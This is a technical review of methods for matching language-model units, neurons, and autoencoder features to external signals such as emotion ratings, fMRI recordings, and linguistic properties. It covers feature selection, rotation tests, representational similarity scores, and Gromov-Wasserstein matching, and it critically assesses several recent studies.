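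Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Estimating the correlations between features requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With $q=0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. One accepted feature was active on 74% of the sentences, and another, with nearly as high a score, was active on only 5%.

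Two of the study's conclusions are too strong. It treats the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations, but the method also rejects features whose information another feature duplicates, and it can miss features that are real but weak. The study also takes strongly negative scores as a sign that features are misleading, although useless features get negative scores about half the time by design.

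The 10% limit holds exactly only if the knockoffs reproduce the full distribution of the original features. It may not hold exactly here, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, whereas autoencoder features are zero on most inputs. The study also used a single random seed, and another draw of knockoffs could select a somewhat different list. Its classifier reached 77.4% accuracy on the training sentences, which doesn't show how well the features would do on new reviews. The experiment shows that the method runs on real autoencoder features and produces a usable list, but a researcher should still test that list on held-out data.

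### Matching many signals at once

Suppose readers rated the messages on several qualities, and the researcher wants a unit for each. The simplest approach gives each quality its best unit, but two qualities may then share one. If the researcher believes that each quality has its own unit, the search has to be one-to-one. The correlations might be:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.60 | 0.55 |
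| Frustration | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Anger and frustration both match unit A best. Assigning unit A to anger leaves frustration with unit B, for a total of 0.80. Swapping the two units raises the total to 1.13. With 20 qualities and 4,096 units, there are too many combinations to try, but the Hungarian algorithm quickly finds the assignment with the highest total.

One-to-one assignment suits a comparison meant to show that two networks contain the same set of units. It can mislead when one unit follows both anger and frustration, because it forces one of the two emotions to match a worse unit. The choice sometimes makes little difference. Delisle and Tan counted an autoencoder feature as recurring in a second training run if some feature there pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7), and they allowed several features to share a partner. In a replication on GPT-2, switching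 to one-to-one matching changed the share of recurring top-50 features by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The type of autoencoder mattered far more. With the Top-K type, only 5.5% of GPT-2's 50 most important features recurred. With an older type, which penalises the total size of the coefficients, all 50 recurred, as did at least 95% in each of the eight models compared. A match to a feature from the older type is therefore much more likely to survive retraining.

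Sometimes one signal needs several units. The researcher can then add units one at a time, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did with their Gaussian probe. Their probe doesn't need retraining for each set of units. With one that did, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 units this way would mean training more than 37,000 probes. They also found that fastText almost always encoded a grammatical attribute in fewer units than BERT did. Because held-out items guide the choice of units, a fair final score needs another set of items that wasn't used in that choice.

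### Are a network's own units special?

A search over units makes sense only if units are better candidates than arbitrary directions. One way to check is to rotate the activations. Suppose units A and B are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and A correlates with anger at 0.6 and B at zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new axes $(A+B)/\sqrt2$ and $(A-B)/\sqrt2$, which each correlate with anger at 0.42. The best single-axis correlation has therefore dropped, even though the distances between messages are unchanged and a linear probe without a weight penalty would predict the ratings exactly as before.

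The same rotation could also have raised the best match, from 0.42 to 0.6, if anger had been spread evenly over both units. If the original axes are arbitrary, random rotations should on average make no difference to the best match. If the original units match the signal better than randomly rotated axes do, the network has put some of the signal on individual units.

de Varda and colleagues ran this test on 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. They read the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and averaged it over the tokens of each sentence. They compared these vectors with three kinds of target: the units of other models, fMRI responses, and linguistic properties.

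For each target, such as a voxel, the researchers used training items to find the unit with the largest absolute correlation and fix its sign. They then measured the correlation on held-out items and averaged over targets. Several targets could share one unit, so that models of different widths could be compared. The researchers repeated the procedure for ten random rotations of the units' axes, and for intermediate steps between the original axes and each rotation. There are as many rotated axes as original units, so searching them gives about as many opportunities for a chance match. Any consistent difference in correlation between the original and rotated axes must therefore come from the directions of the axes.

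#### Other models and brains

The comparison between models paired Pythia-160M with each of the others and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. Each pair processed the same 627 sentences. The average correlation between matched units was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a small drop that occurred in all 12 pairs. The two Pythias had the highest correlation, 0.30, though rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

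The fMRI data came from two experiments. Everyone in the first read the same 384 sentences, and everyone in the second read the same 243. Matching each voxel with its best unit gave an average correlation of 0.065 in the larger experiment and 0.071 in the smaller. Random rotation reduced these by 17% and 27%, to 0.054 and 0.052. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. The test sentences came from passages absent from the training set, which prevents the leakage that Hadidi and colleagues found in earlier work.

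The supplement reports the voxels' reliability, which allows a rough estimate of the noise ceiling. The selected voxels' responses correlated between two scanning sessions at 0.089 in the larger experiment and 0.131 in the smaller. Most participants had three sessions, and averaging over them gives ceilings of about 0.48 and 0.56. A single unit reached only about 13% or 14% of the best possible score. The true ceilings are probably lower, because choosing the most reliable voxels is also a search and inflates their measured reliability.

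#### Linguistic properties and the best rotation

The third comparison used five sets of linguistic properties. Three consist of pairs of acceptable and unacceptable examples: endings on made-up words, sentences testing 12 kinds of grammar, and statements about categories (caterpillars are insects, not gems). The other two are people's ratings of 13,372 words, one on six senses and the other on three dimensions of emotion.

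A random rotation is a weak baseline, so de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that matched best. An optimiser started from the original axes and adjusted the rotation to raise the matching score on training items. They kept the rotation that scored best on validation items and evaluated it on test items. They call the result a ceiling for matching by single axes, although an optimiser can miss the true maximum.

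| Linguistic property | Gain of original units over random axes | Models with a gain | Correlation after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The last column comes from a single rotation fitted to all the linguistic properties together. Separate rotations for each task did no better, so one set of axes is enough for all of them. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because there are only 23 targets and even the narrowest models have 768 units, so there are plenty of axes to turn a different one towards each target. For a single target, the best rotation works much like a linear probe.

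On every target, all 12 models scored higher after the best rotation than with their original axes. The gap was large when the targets were other models or linguistic properties, and smaller when they were brains. On all the language-responsive voxels in the smaller experiment, for example, random axes scored 0.036, the original axes 0.047 and the best rotation 0.067. The original axes' score was about a third of the way from random to best.

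De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they fall between fully arbitrary axes, which would do no better than random ones, and fully canonical axes, which would do as well as the best rotation. They note that earlier work on vision networks and sensory areas of the brain found the original axes much closer to the optimum.

#### Where the preference comes from

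Training produces most of the effect. For two Pythia models with different seeds, the average gain from using the original axes was 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training it had risen to 0.014, with the largest increase after about 60 billion tokens. One possible cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones.

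The original axes also make it easier to read out a signal from a few units. In every model de Varda and colleagues tested, linear probes fitted to the linguistic properties had weights more concentrated on a few units with the original axes than with any random rotation.

The gains are only a few hundredths of a correlation, and the largest model tested has 3 billion parameters. The brain result in the smaller experiment becomes marginal when the matching uses signed rather than absolute correlations, which de Varda and colleagues attribute to an oddity in the late layers of GPT-2 XL. The original units still beat random axes in all 32 combinations of four layer depths and eight targets, 28 of them significantly.

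### The case for searching neurons first

Single units in the residual stream are therefore better candidates than random directions, but much worse than the best directions. The recent enthusiasm for neurons concerns a different part of the network, the MLP blocks. These blocks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons special, because a rotation would change what the block computes.

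Cammarata's October 2026 essay made the strongest claim for neurons. Its best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which had long been a standard illustration of a neuron with unrelated meanings. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In his account, a neuron acquires extra meanings by generalising from its first one. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

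Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, and that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

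These percentages depend on what counts as one meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the essay an important update but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its example neurons still have more than one meaning. A loose definition matters in a search for anger because a neuron that detects something broad, such as blunt language, could correlate with anger and still be the wrong match.

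In November, Shone and Dunlap published further evidence using a different criterion. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so they examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes software with religion. An automated description of when it fires didn't mention John.

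They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts. Arora and colleagues found that grammar is similarly spread out, with a circuit of about 100 neurons controlling whether a verb agrees with its subject. So even if every neuron were readable, the single best match might account for only a small part of a behaviour.

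#### What this changes in the search

A researcher looking for anger should include MLP neurons alongside residual units, directions and autoencoder features, and should score each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The two signs can play different roles, and a single score could blur their relations to the rating or cancel them out. If the signal is something the model writes, such as an apology, the vector that each neuron adds to the output is a second source of evidence. Rare meanings are easy to miss. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which would not show up in a few hundred customer messages.

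Researchers can also choose neurons without using the ratings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons from their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and their effect on the output. The chosen neurons were mostly better at spotting harmful text than searches by keyword or similarity, but classifiers trained on labels usually did better still. Because this method doesn't use the ratings, all 1,000 messages remain available to test the chosen neurons.

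Searching more candidates only slightly raises the best correlation expected by chance. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, almost 19 times as many candidates as the autoencoder in the example. If none of them were related to anger, about 15,000 would pass the 0.05 threshold, but the best correlation on 300 messages would be about 0.27, up from about 0.24 for the autoencoder. Collecting more messages lowers this chance correlation far more than removing candidates does. With 1,000 search messages, the best of the 307,200 unrelated neurons would reach about 0.15.

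## Comparing distances between items when the items are paired

A search for one matching feature can fail even when the layer as a whole reflects the signal, for example when thousands of units each carry a little information about anger. When the items are paired, a researcher can instead compare the whole table of activations with a table of outside measurements. Neuroscientists often compare models with brains this way, and most of the evidence on how far to trust the resulting scores comes from their work.

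### Four scores

$X$ is the table of activations, with one row per item and one column per unit. $Y$ is a table of outside measurements on the same items, such as 20 ratings or several thousand voxels per item. Each row must refer to the same item in both tables, but the numbers of columns can differ. In the formulas, every column has its mean subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a table's squared entries.

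Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two items within each table. This gives two dissimilarity matrices, and the score is their correlation over all pairs of items:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\big)$$

The distance can be Euclidean, or 1 minus the correlation between the two items' vectors.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the HSIC statistic rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In its usual linear form, the similarity of two items is the sum of the products of their activations, so the similarity tables are $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$:

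$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The second form comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which shows that comparing similarities between items amounts to adding up the squared covariances between every unit and every measurement.

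Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of units and the weighted sum of measurements that correlate most strongly, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found:

$$\rho_i=\max_{a_i,b_i}\operatorname{corr}(Xa_i,\,Yb_i)$$

A common summary is the average of the $\rho_i^2$.

Linear prediction fits weights $B$ that turn activations $X$ into measurements $Y$, and is scored by the share of variance explained, $R^2=1-\lVert Y-XB\rVert_F^2/\lVert Y\rVert_F^2$. For held-out items, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) divides the model's squared error by that of a rule that always predicts the training average, and subtracts the ratio from 1. A negative score means the model predicted worse than that rule. When $Y$ is a brain recording, researchers often call the result a brain score.

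### What each score ignores

| Score | Rotating the activations | Scaling them all equally | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | No change | No change | Changes |
| RSA, correlation distance | Can change | No change | Changes |
| Linear CKA | No change | No change | Changes |
| CCA | No change | No change | No change |
| Linear prediction from the activations, without a penalty | No change | No change | No change |

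An invertible linear map can stretch one direction a hundredfold and shrink another, as long as no information is lost. Most rows follow Kornblith and colleagues, and *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) gives the conditions for RSA. Correlation distance is an exception because it subtracts each item's average over the units, and that average depends on the axes. For linear prediction, the last column applies only to the activations, because stretching the measurements changes the score.

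Researchers may want a similarity score to ignore all invertible linear maps, because the network's next layer could undo them. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are items. With 1,000 messages and 4,096 units, CCA gives the real activations and a table of random numbers the same score. Linear prediction avoids this problem only if the researcher scores it on held-out items.

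CKA has a milder problem. Each item is highly similar to itself in both tables, which raises the score even when nothing else matches. Two independent tables of random numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, have a linear CKA of about 0.80. An unbiased version corrects for this. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) examines the correction for comparisons with brains.

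RSA and CKA also depend mostly on the directions in which the activations vary most. In the layers where Delisle and Tan found almost all the variance along one direction, both scores would mainly compare that direction with the signal.

### Four messages

Suppose readers gave four messages anger ratings of 1, 2, 9 and 10. A layer places the same messages at 2, 1, 10 and 9 along one direction. It separates calm from angry, but it has the two calm messages in the wrong order, and the two angry ones as well. The dissimilarity matrices are

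$$D^{\text{ratings}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&8&9\\1&0&7&8\\8&7&0&1\\9&8&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad D^{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&8&7\\1&0&9&8\\8&9&0&1\\7&8&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix has six pairwise distances: 1, 8, 9, 7, 8, 1 for the ratings and 1, 8, 7, 9, 8, 1 for the layer. The two sets have a correlation of 0.94. CKA, CCA and linear prediction (fitted and scored on the same four messages) also give 0.94. A layer that encoded only whether a message was calm or angry, with distance 0 within a group and 1 between groups, would score higher on RSA, at 0.985.

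The error shows up if the researcher correlates only the four distances between a calm and an angry message. These are 8, 9, 7 and 8 in the ratings and 8, 7, 9 and 8 in the layer, so their correlation is −1. With more items, the researcher can include the category matrix in a regression as a competing predictor and measure what the layer's distances add. Yang and colleagues used this kind of regression in their artificial-language study. Two of their models had the same architecture, but one learned to predict the next token and the other to judge grammar from feedback. The two models' hidden-layer distances correlated at only about 0.08, and the prediction model explained the largest unique share of the variation in the brain distances.

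Six distances from four messages aren't six independent observations, so the permutation test for the p-value should shuffle the messages, moving whole rows and columns of one matrix together.

Scores based on nearest neighbours can also be high when two models share only broad categories. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, compared models on 108 instructions such as "go to the red ball". In an agent trained to carry out the instructions, about 70% to 73% of each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours were also among its 15 nearest in several language models. But the instructions combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so each shares its verb phrase with 17 others. Two models that grouped the instructions by verb phrase and otherwise placed them at random would share about 88% of nearest neighbours.

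### How much of a brain score simple features explain

Brain recordings pose the same problem, since a language model's activations reflect sentence length and position as well as meaning. Feghhi and colleagues measure how much of a model's score a set of simple features $M$ accounts for:

$$\Omega=1-\frac{R^2_{M+\text{LLM}}-R^2_M}{R^2_{\text{LLM}}}$$

If the simple features explain 5% of the variance, the language model 4%, and both together 5.5%, then $\Omega=1-0.5/4$, or 87.5%.

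Hadidi and colleagues applied this measure to GPT2-XL after fixing the splits. On the passage data, the simple features were position in the passage, word rate and GloVe vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. Together they accounted for over 85% of what GPT2-XL explained, and adding GPT2-XL significantly improved the prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels. On the other two datasets, position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% and nearly 100%, respectively. The brain responses may still reflect language, because position in a passage is correlated with the content of the sentences.

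Linear prediction is also poor at distinguishing between models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. In almost every brain region, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did. Several very different models were effectively tied for best.

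They therefore also required a model of a brain region to reproduce that region's profile, meaning how well one person's activity in the region matches each of another person's regions. For example, a model of the first visual area should match that area well and later areas less well, as the real area does. The profiles were stable across people, but no model reproduced them as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest ordinary scores but reproduced the profiles of most regions badly.

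### L-PACT: four stages beyond a prediction score

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, built this requirement into a sequence of tests called L-PACT. The data were recordings of people listening to speech or watching films, from electrodes in or on the brain (Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG) and from magnetic sensors outside the head (MEG-MASC). To count as aligned, a model has to pass all four stages:

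- Prediction. The model's features predict held-out recordings better than a baseline of nuisance features, and better than the best of several severe controls.
- Relations. The model's profile of matches across recording sites resembles a brain site's profile more than any control profile does.
- Stripping. Removing one kind of information from the features, such as how surprising each word is, harms the prediction of the matching brain signal more than that of other signals.
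- Reliability. The model's margin over the controls reaches a set fraction of the agreement between repeated brain measurements.

The nuisance baseline covers ordinary properties of the stimulus that could predict the recordings without a language model. The severe controls are mostly damaged or random versions of the features, including random numbers with the same autocorrelation, shuffled tokens, swapped layer labels and real features shifted in time. A time shift keeps the slow drift of the features but breaks their link to the words, so if the shifted features predict equally well, that link wasn't responsible for the prediction.

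| Stage | Comparisons that pass a looser rule | Comparisons that pass L-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 196 of 414 beat the nuisance baseline | 0 |
| Relations | 1,224 of 2,304 have a positive similarity | 0 |
| Stripping | 2,710 of 4,320 lose accuracy | 0 |
| Reliability | 809 of 2,304 reach a quarter of the ceiling before subtracting controls | 0 |

None of the six models, all very small by current standards, passed any stage. They were three versions of GPT-2 (the original, the larger Medium and the smaller DistilGPT-2), two Qwen models (Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) and Pythia-160M.

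Jia ran positive controls to check that the tests can detect a signal. A synthetic signal planted in artificial data passed all four stages. In Brain Treebank, one run's brain profile matched another run's better than a shuffled profile did in 744 of 864 comparisons. The same check between people failed in Podcast ECoG. Simpler signals were also detectable in places, including responses to the start of a word and to the loudness of the audio.

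The positive controls don't show that the prediction stage would detect a weak but genuine match. The planted signal scored 0.99 at that stage, far above any real brain score, and the brain-to-brain check covered only relations and reliability. The models' raw predictions were also unusually poor, with a positive correlation in only 35 of 138 comparisons. In the other 103, there was no apparent success for the controls to explain away.

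The rule is also strict, because taking the best of several noisy controls favours the controls. When the comparison used the average of the top three controls instead, 25 predictive and 435 relational comparisons passed. After exclusions, each dataset supplied only one independent unit for the model results, so the study has no useful error bars for them. L-PACT is a good list of tests that a claim of alignment should pass, but these results are weak evidence about language models in general.

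### Is the match specific to human language?

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compares models trained on text with three control models trained on protein sequences. The controls learned to fill in masked tokens, as BERT does. Six people read 243 sentences in an fMRI scanner, and Parra used each model's layers to predict the responses of the most reliable voxels in language regions. After dividing the correlations by a noise ceiling of 0.32, the protein models scored at most 0.03, while the text-trained models ranged from 0.23 for a version of XLM-RoBERTa to 0.65 for OPT-2.7B.

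This is good evidence that architecture and training objective alone don't produce the match. It doesn't show that the match comes from processing sentences, because a protein model also can't usefully tell English words apart. The 243 sentences come from the passage data on which Hadidi and colleagues found that position, word rate and GloVe vectors explained most of GPT2-XL's score. A GloVe control would have tested the more interesting claim, that sentence processing matters.

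Parra also doesn't say whether sentences from the same passage stayed in the same split. If they didn't, the gap is probably too large, because sentences in a passage share a topic that only a text-trained model would pick up. OPT-2.7B's unbiased CKA with the six brains peaked at 0.61 to 0.87 in its final layers. But CKA was largely predictable from the brain scores, so it adds little independent support.

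### When prediction is the only claim

A prediction score can be useful even if the model works nothing like a brain. Höfling and colleagues accept ordinary scores as a way to choose a predictive tool and ask for stricter evidence only when someone claims the model computes the way the brain does. Jia likewise says a negative L-PACT result doesn't contradict a positive prediction result.

Samuel Nastase made this point in *Open reviews* (2025), reviewing an earlier version of the paper by Hadidi and colleagues. He agreed that shuffled splits had undermined some influential results, but worried that readers would dismiss brain prediction altogether. He listed more than a dozen studies that had held out contiguous stretches of data or entire stories. He also pointed out that language models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better in larger datasets, including one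 with fMRI from 100 people. Hadidi and colleagues found no reliable relation of this kind in their three small datasets, and they limit their conclusion to those datasets.

The reply is right, but a claim about prediction still requires a score from properly held-out items, and a claim that the language model contributes something also requires a comparison with simple features. Suppose a company wants to predict how angry readers will find a message, and one of the model's layers does this well. If message length predicts the ratings equally well, the layer's predictions are still accurate, but the company could do as well by counting words.

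## Matching items when no pairing is given

The scores that compare distances work only if the researcher knows which row of activations goes with which row of measurements. If the identifiers of the 1,000 messages are lost, the researcher has to search for the pairing that makes the distances within the two tables agree best. Below, a "matching" means any one-to-one guess at the lost pairing.

### Three messages and six matchings

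Take three messages, A, B and C. In the activations, the distance from A to B is 3, from B to C is 4, and from A to C is 5. The table of scores has three unlabelled rows. Rows 1 and 2 are 3.1 apart, rows 2 and 3 are 4.2 apart, and rows 1 and 3 are 4.9 apart.

To find the cost of a matching, compare each distance in the activations with the corresponding distance in the scores, square the difference, and add up the three results. If A goes with row 1, B with row 2 and C with row 3, the cost is $0.1^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.06$. With three items there are only six matchings, so it's easy to list them all:

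| Rows matched to A, B, C | Score distances compared with 3, 4, 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.1, 4.2, 4.9 | 0.06 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3.1, 4.9, 4.2 | 1.46 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4.2, 3.1, 4.9 | 2.26 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4.9, 3.1, 4.2 | 5.06 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4.2, 4.9, 3.1 | 5.86 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4.9, 4.2, 3.1 | 7.26 |

The correct matching has by far the smallest mismatch, although none of the distances agree exactly. This works because the three sides have clearly different lengths. If two of them were equal, two matchings would tie. The two tables must also be on the same scale, so researchers usually rescale each one first, for example so that its largest distance is 1.

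### Quadratic assignment and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Let $D$ be the table of distances between activation vectors and $D'$ the table of distances between rows of scores. A matching $\pi$ pairs message $i$ with row $\pi(i)$, and the best matching is

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)^2$$

The sum counts every pair of messages twice, so the correct matching in the example has a value of 0.12 here.

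This is a quadratic assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm can't solve it, because it needs a separate score for each match, and here matching A with row 1 has no score until B or C also has a partner. Changing one match also changes the scores of the others. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. A computer can list all 3,628,800 matchings of ten items, but 20 items have about $2.4\times10^{18}$.

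The Gromov-Wasserstein distance replaces all-or-nothing matches with a table of weights $\Gamma$, called a transport plan, where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight that links message $i$ to row $k$:

$$\mathrm{GW}=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

With three items on each side, every row and column of $\Gamma$ must add up to 1/3. The correct matching puts a weight of 1/3 on each true pair and zero elsewhere, which gives $0.12/9\approx0.013$. A plan may also split message A between rows 1 and 2, so a solver can improve a plan in small steps and the two sides can have different numbers of items.

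### Running the search

Small steps can lead to a plan that no further small step improves, even though a much better plan exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, researchers add a term that rewards spreading the weights out:

$$\mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon=\min_{\Gamma}\Big[\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}-\varepsilon H(\Gamma)\Big]$$

$H(\Gamma)$ is the entropy of the plan, which is highest when every message is linked equally to every row. A large $\varepsilon$ blurs the matches, and a small one makes the solver more likely to get stuck. Two studies from overlapping teams, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, and Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used the same routine:

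1. Compute the table of distances within each system.
2. Pick a value of $\varepsilon$, fill $\Gamma$ with random weights, and run the solver until it stops improving.
3. Repeat this 500 times with different values of $\varepsilon$ and new random weights.
4. Compute the cost of each of the 500 plans without the entropy term, and keep the plan with the lowest cost.
5. If the true pairing is available for evaluation, only now use it. Match each item to the partner with the most weight and count how many matches are correct.

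Choosing the plan by accuracy in step 4 would use the pairing that the method is supposed to do without, and it would inflate the score. A random matching gets one item right on average, however many items there are, because each of $n$ items has a $1/n$ chance of being matched correctly. The best of 500 random matchings typically gets about five right, which is 50% of a set of 10 items, 5% of 93 and 0.3% of 1,854. Takahashi and colleagues reported both the most accurate plan and the plan with the lowest transport cost. They simulated a separate chance level for the most accurate plan by drawing 500 random matchings, recording the best accuracy, and repeating this 1,000 times.

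### When the solver fails

In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) measured how often solvers get stuck on a suboptimal matching between image models and language models. Their work follows the "platonic representation hypothesis", the conjecture that large models trained on different kinds of data converge on a similar geometry. For each of ten classes, such as cat and airplane, they averaged an image model's vectors over pictures of the class, and a language model's vectors over several phrases that name it. They then tried to pair the ten image vectors with the ten text vectors from the distances alone. With ten classes, they could check every matching to find the one with the lowest cost, the global optimum.

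For one pair of models, DINOv2 (an image model trained without labels) and the language model All-Roberta-large-v1, the averages over 20 random halves of the pictures were:

| Solver | Cost | Classes matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 1.81 | 6.5% |
| LocalCKA | 0.53 | 18.5% |
| Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein | 1.31 | 33.5% |
| FAQ | 0.55 | 38.0% |
| MPOpt | 0.33 | 94.0% |
| Global optimum | 0.32 | 100% |

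LocalCKA and FAQ, two approximate solvers, reduced the objective to less than half its value for a random matching but still got most classes wrong. A matching with a fairly low objective value can therefore be nearly useless. MPOpt, a solver from computer vision, did well here because it found the global optimum in 90% of runs. But in eight of the 12 combinations of models and datasets that Schnaus and colleagues tested, MPOpt matched no class correctly.

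#### When the cheapest matching is wrong

Finding the global optimum doesn't guarantee a correct matching. Across the 12 combinations, the global optimum matched between 10% and 100% of the classes correctly. The 10% result, which is no better than chance, came from pairing DeiT, an image classifier trained on labels, with the language model all-mpnet-base-v2. LocalCKA's matchings scored slightly worse on the objective (0.30 against 0.27, where lower is better) but got 68% of the classes right.

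A wrong answer can thus mean that the solver missed the best-scoring matching, or that the best-scoring matching is wrong. If the true pairing is available for evaluation, scoring it often shows which happened. If it scores better than the solver's answer, the search failed. If it scores worse, a wrong matching fits the two systems' distances better than the true one does, and a better solver wouldn't help.

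#### More classes

Schnaus and colleagues also matched subsets of 10 to 100 classes from two larger datasets, ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy was high for small subsets and fell as they grew, and most of the accurate matchings involved fewer than 40 classes. These results are optimistic because the team used the true pairing to pick subsets whose distances already agreed well between the models, which isn't possible when the pairing is unknown.

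The solver built for these larger problems also computes a lower bound, a number that no matching's cost can go below. When a matching's cost equals the bound, that matching is optimal. On CIFAR-100, the solver proved its answer optimal for up to 40 classes. Gurobi, a commercial solver, produced no solution within 90 minutes for more than 40. At 100 classes, the new solver still left a considerable gap between its best matching and the bound, so a poor result at that size could come from either kind of failure. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of items, so doubling the items takes about 32 times as long, and it is far too slow to match a thousand messages.

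The demonstration was an image classifier built without any labelled images. It sorted the pictures into ten clusters, matched the cluster centres with the class names, and gave every picture the name matched to its cluster. The best version labelled 51% of the pictures correctly, against 10% by chance. The main obstacle was the matching rather than the clustering. For one of the models, the blind matching gave 45%, but the correct matching would have given 85%.

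#### What also holds for untrained networks

Schnaus and colleagues started from the true pairing of images with captions, shuffled a growing share of it, and measured how well the image and text geometries agreed. Agreement fell steadily as they shuffled more. The same steady fall appeared with untrained image networks and even with raw pixels, though agreement was lower throughout. This is the result they say also holds for networks with random weights, and it is easy to confuse with their other results.

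They attribute this steady fall in agreement to the pictures themselves. Photos of animals, for instance, often share a green background, so related classes already have similar pixels, and a random network roughly preserves the distances between its inputs. They don't claim that blind matching works for untrained networks. The steady fall doesn't imply that it does, since an average tendency can be far too weak to single out the correct matching among millions.

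### Human similarity choices and the layers of image networks

Takahashi and colleagues came closest to this report's problem, because they matched human behaviour with activations. The behaviour came from the THINGS dataset of 4.7 million choices. In each one, a person saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. From these choices, the team fitted a vector for each of 1,854 objects so that objects people treated as similar got similar vectors. The activations came from the final layer of each of 27 image networks shown the same 1,854 pictures.

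They first compared the distances using the known pairing. The correlation was about 0.4 for most networks trained on labelled images and for most self-supervised networks, which are trained on images alone. It was slightly higher, about 0.5, for CLIP models, which learn from images with captions.

Matching without the pairing separated the networks much more clearly. Three of the eight CLIP models matched around 20% of the objects exactly, and the best of them reached 26.2%, or about 486 objects. A random matching would get one right. Some networks trained on labels reached about 10%. No self-supervised network did better than chance, but two also reached about 10% after further training on labels.

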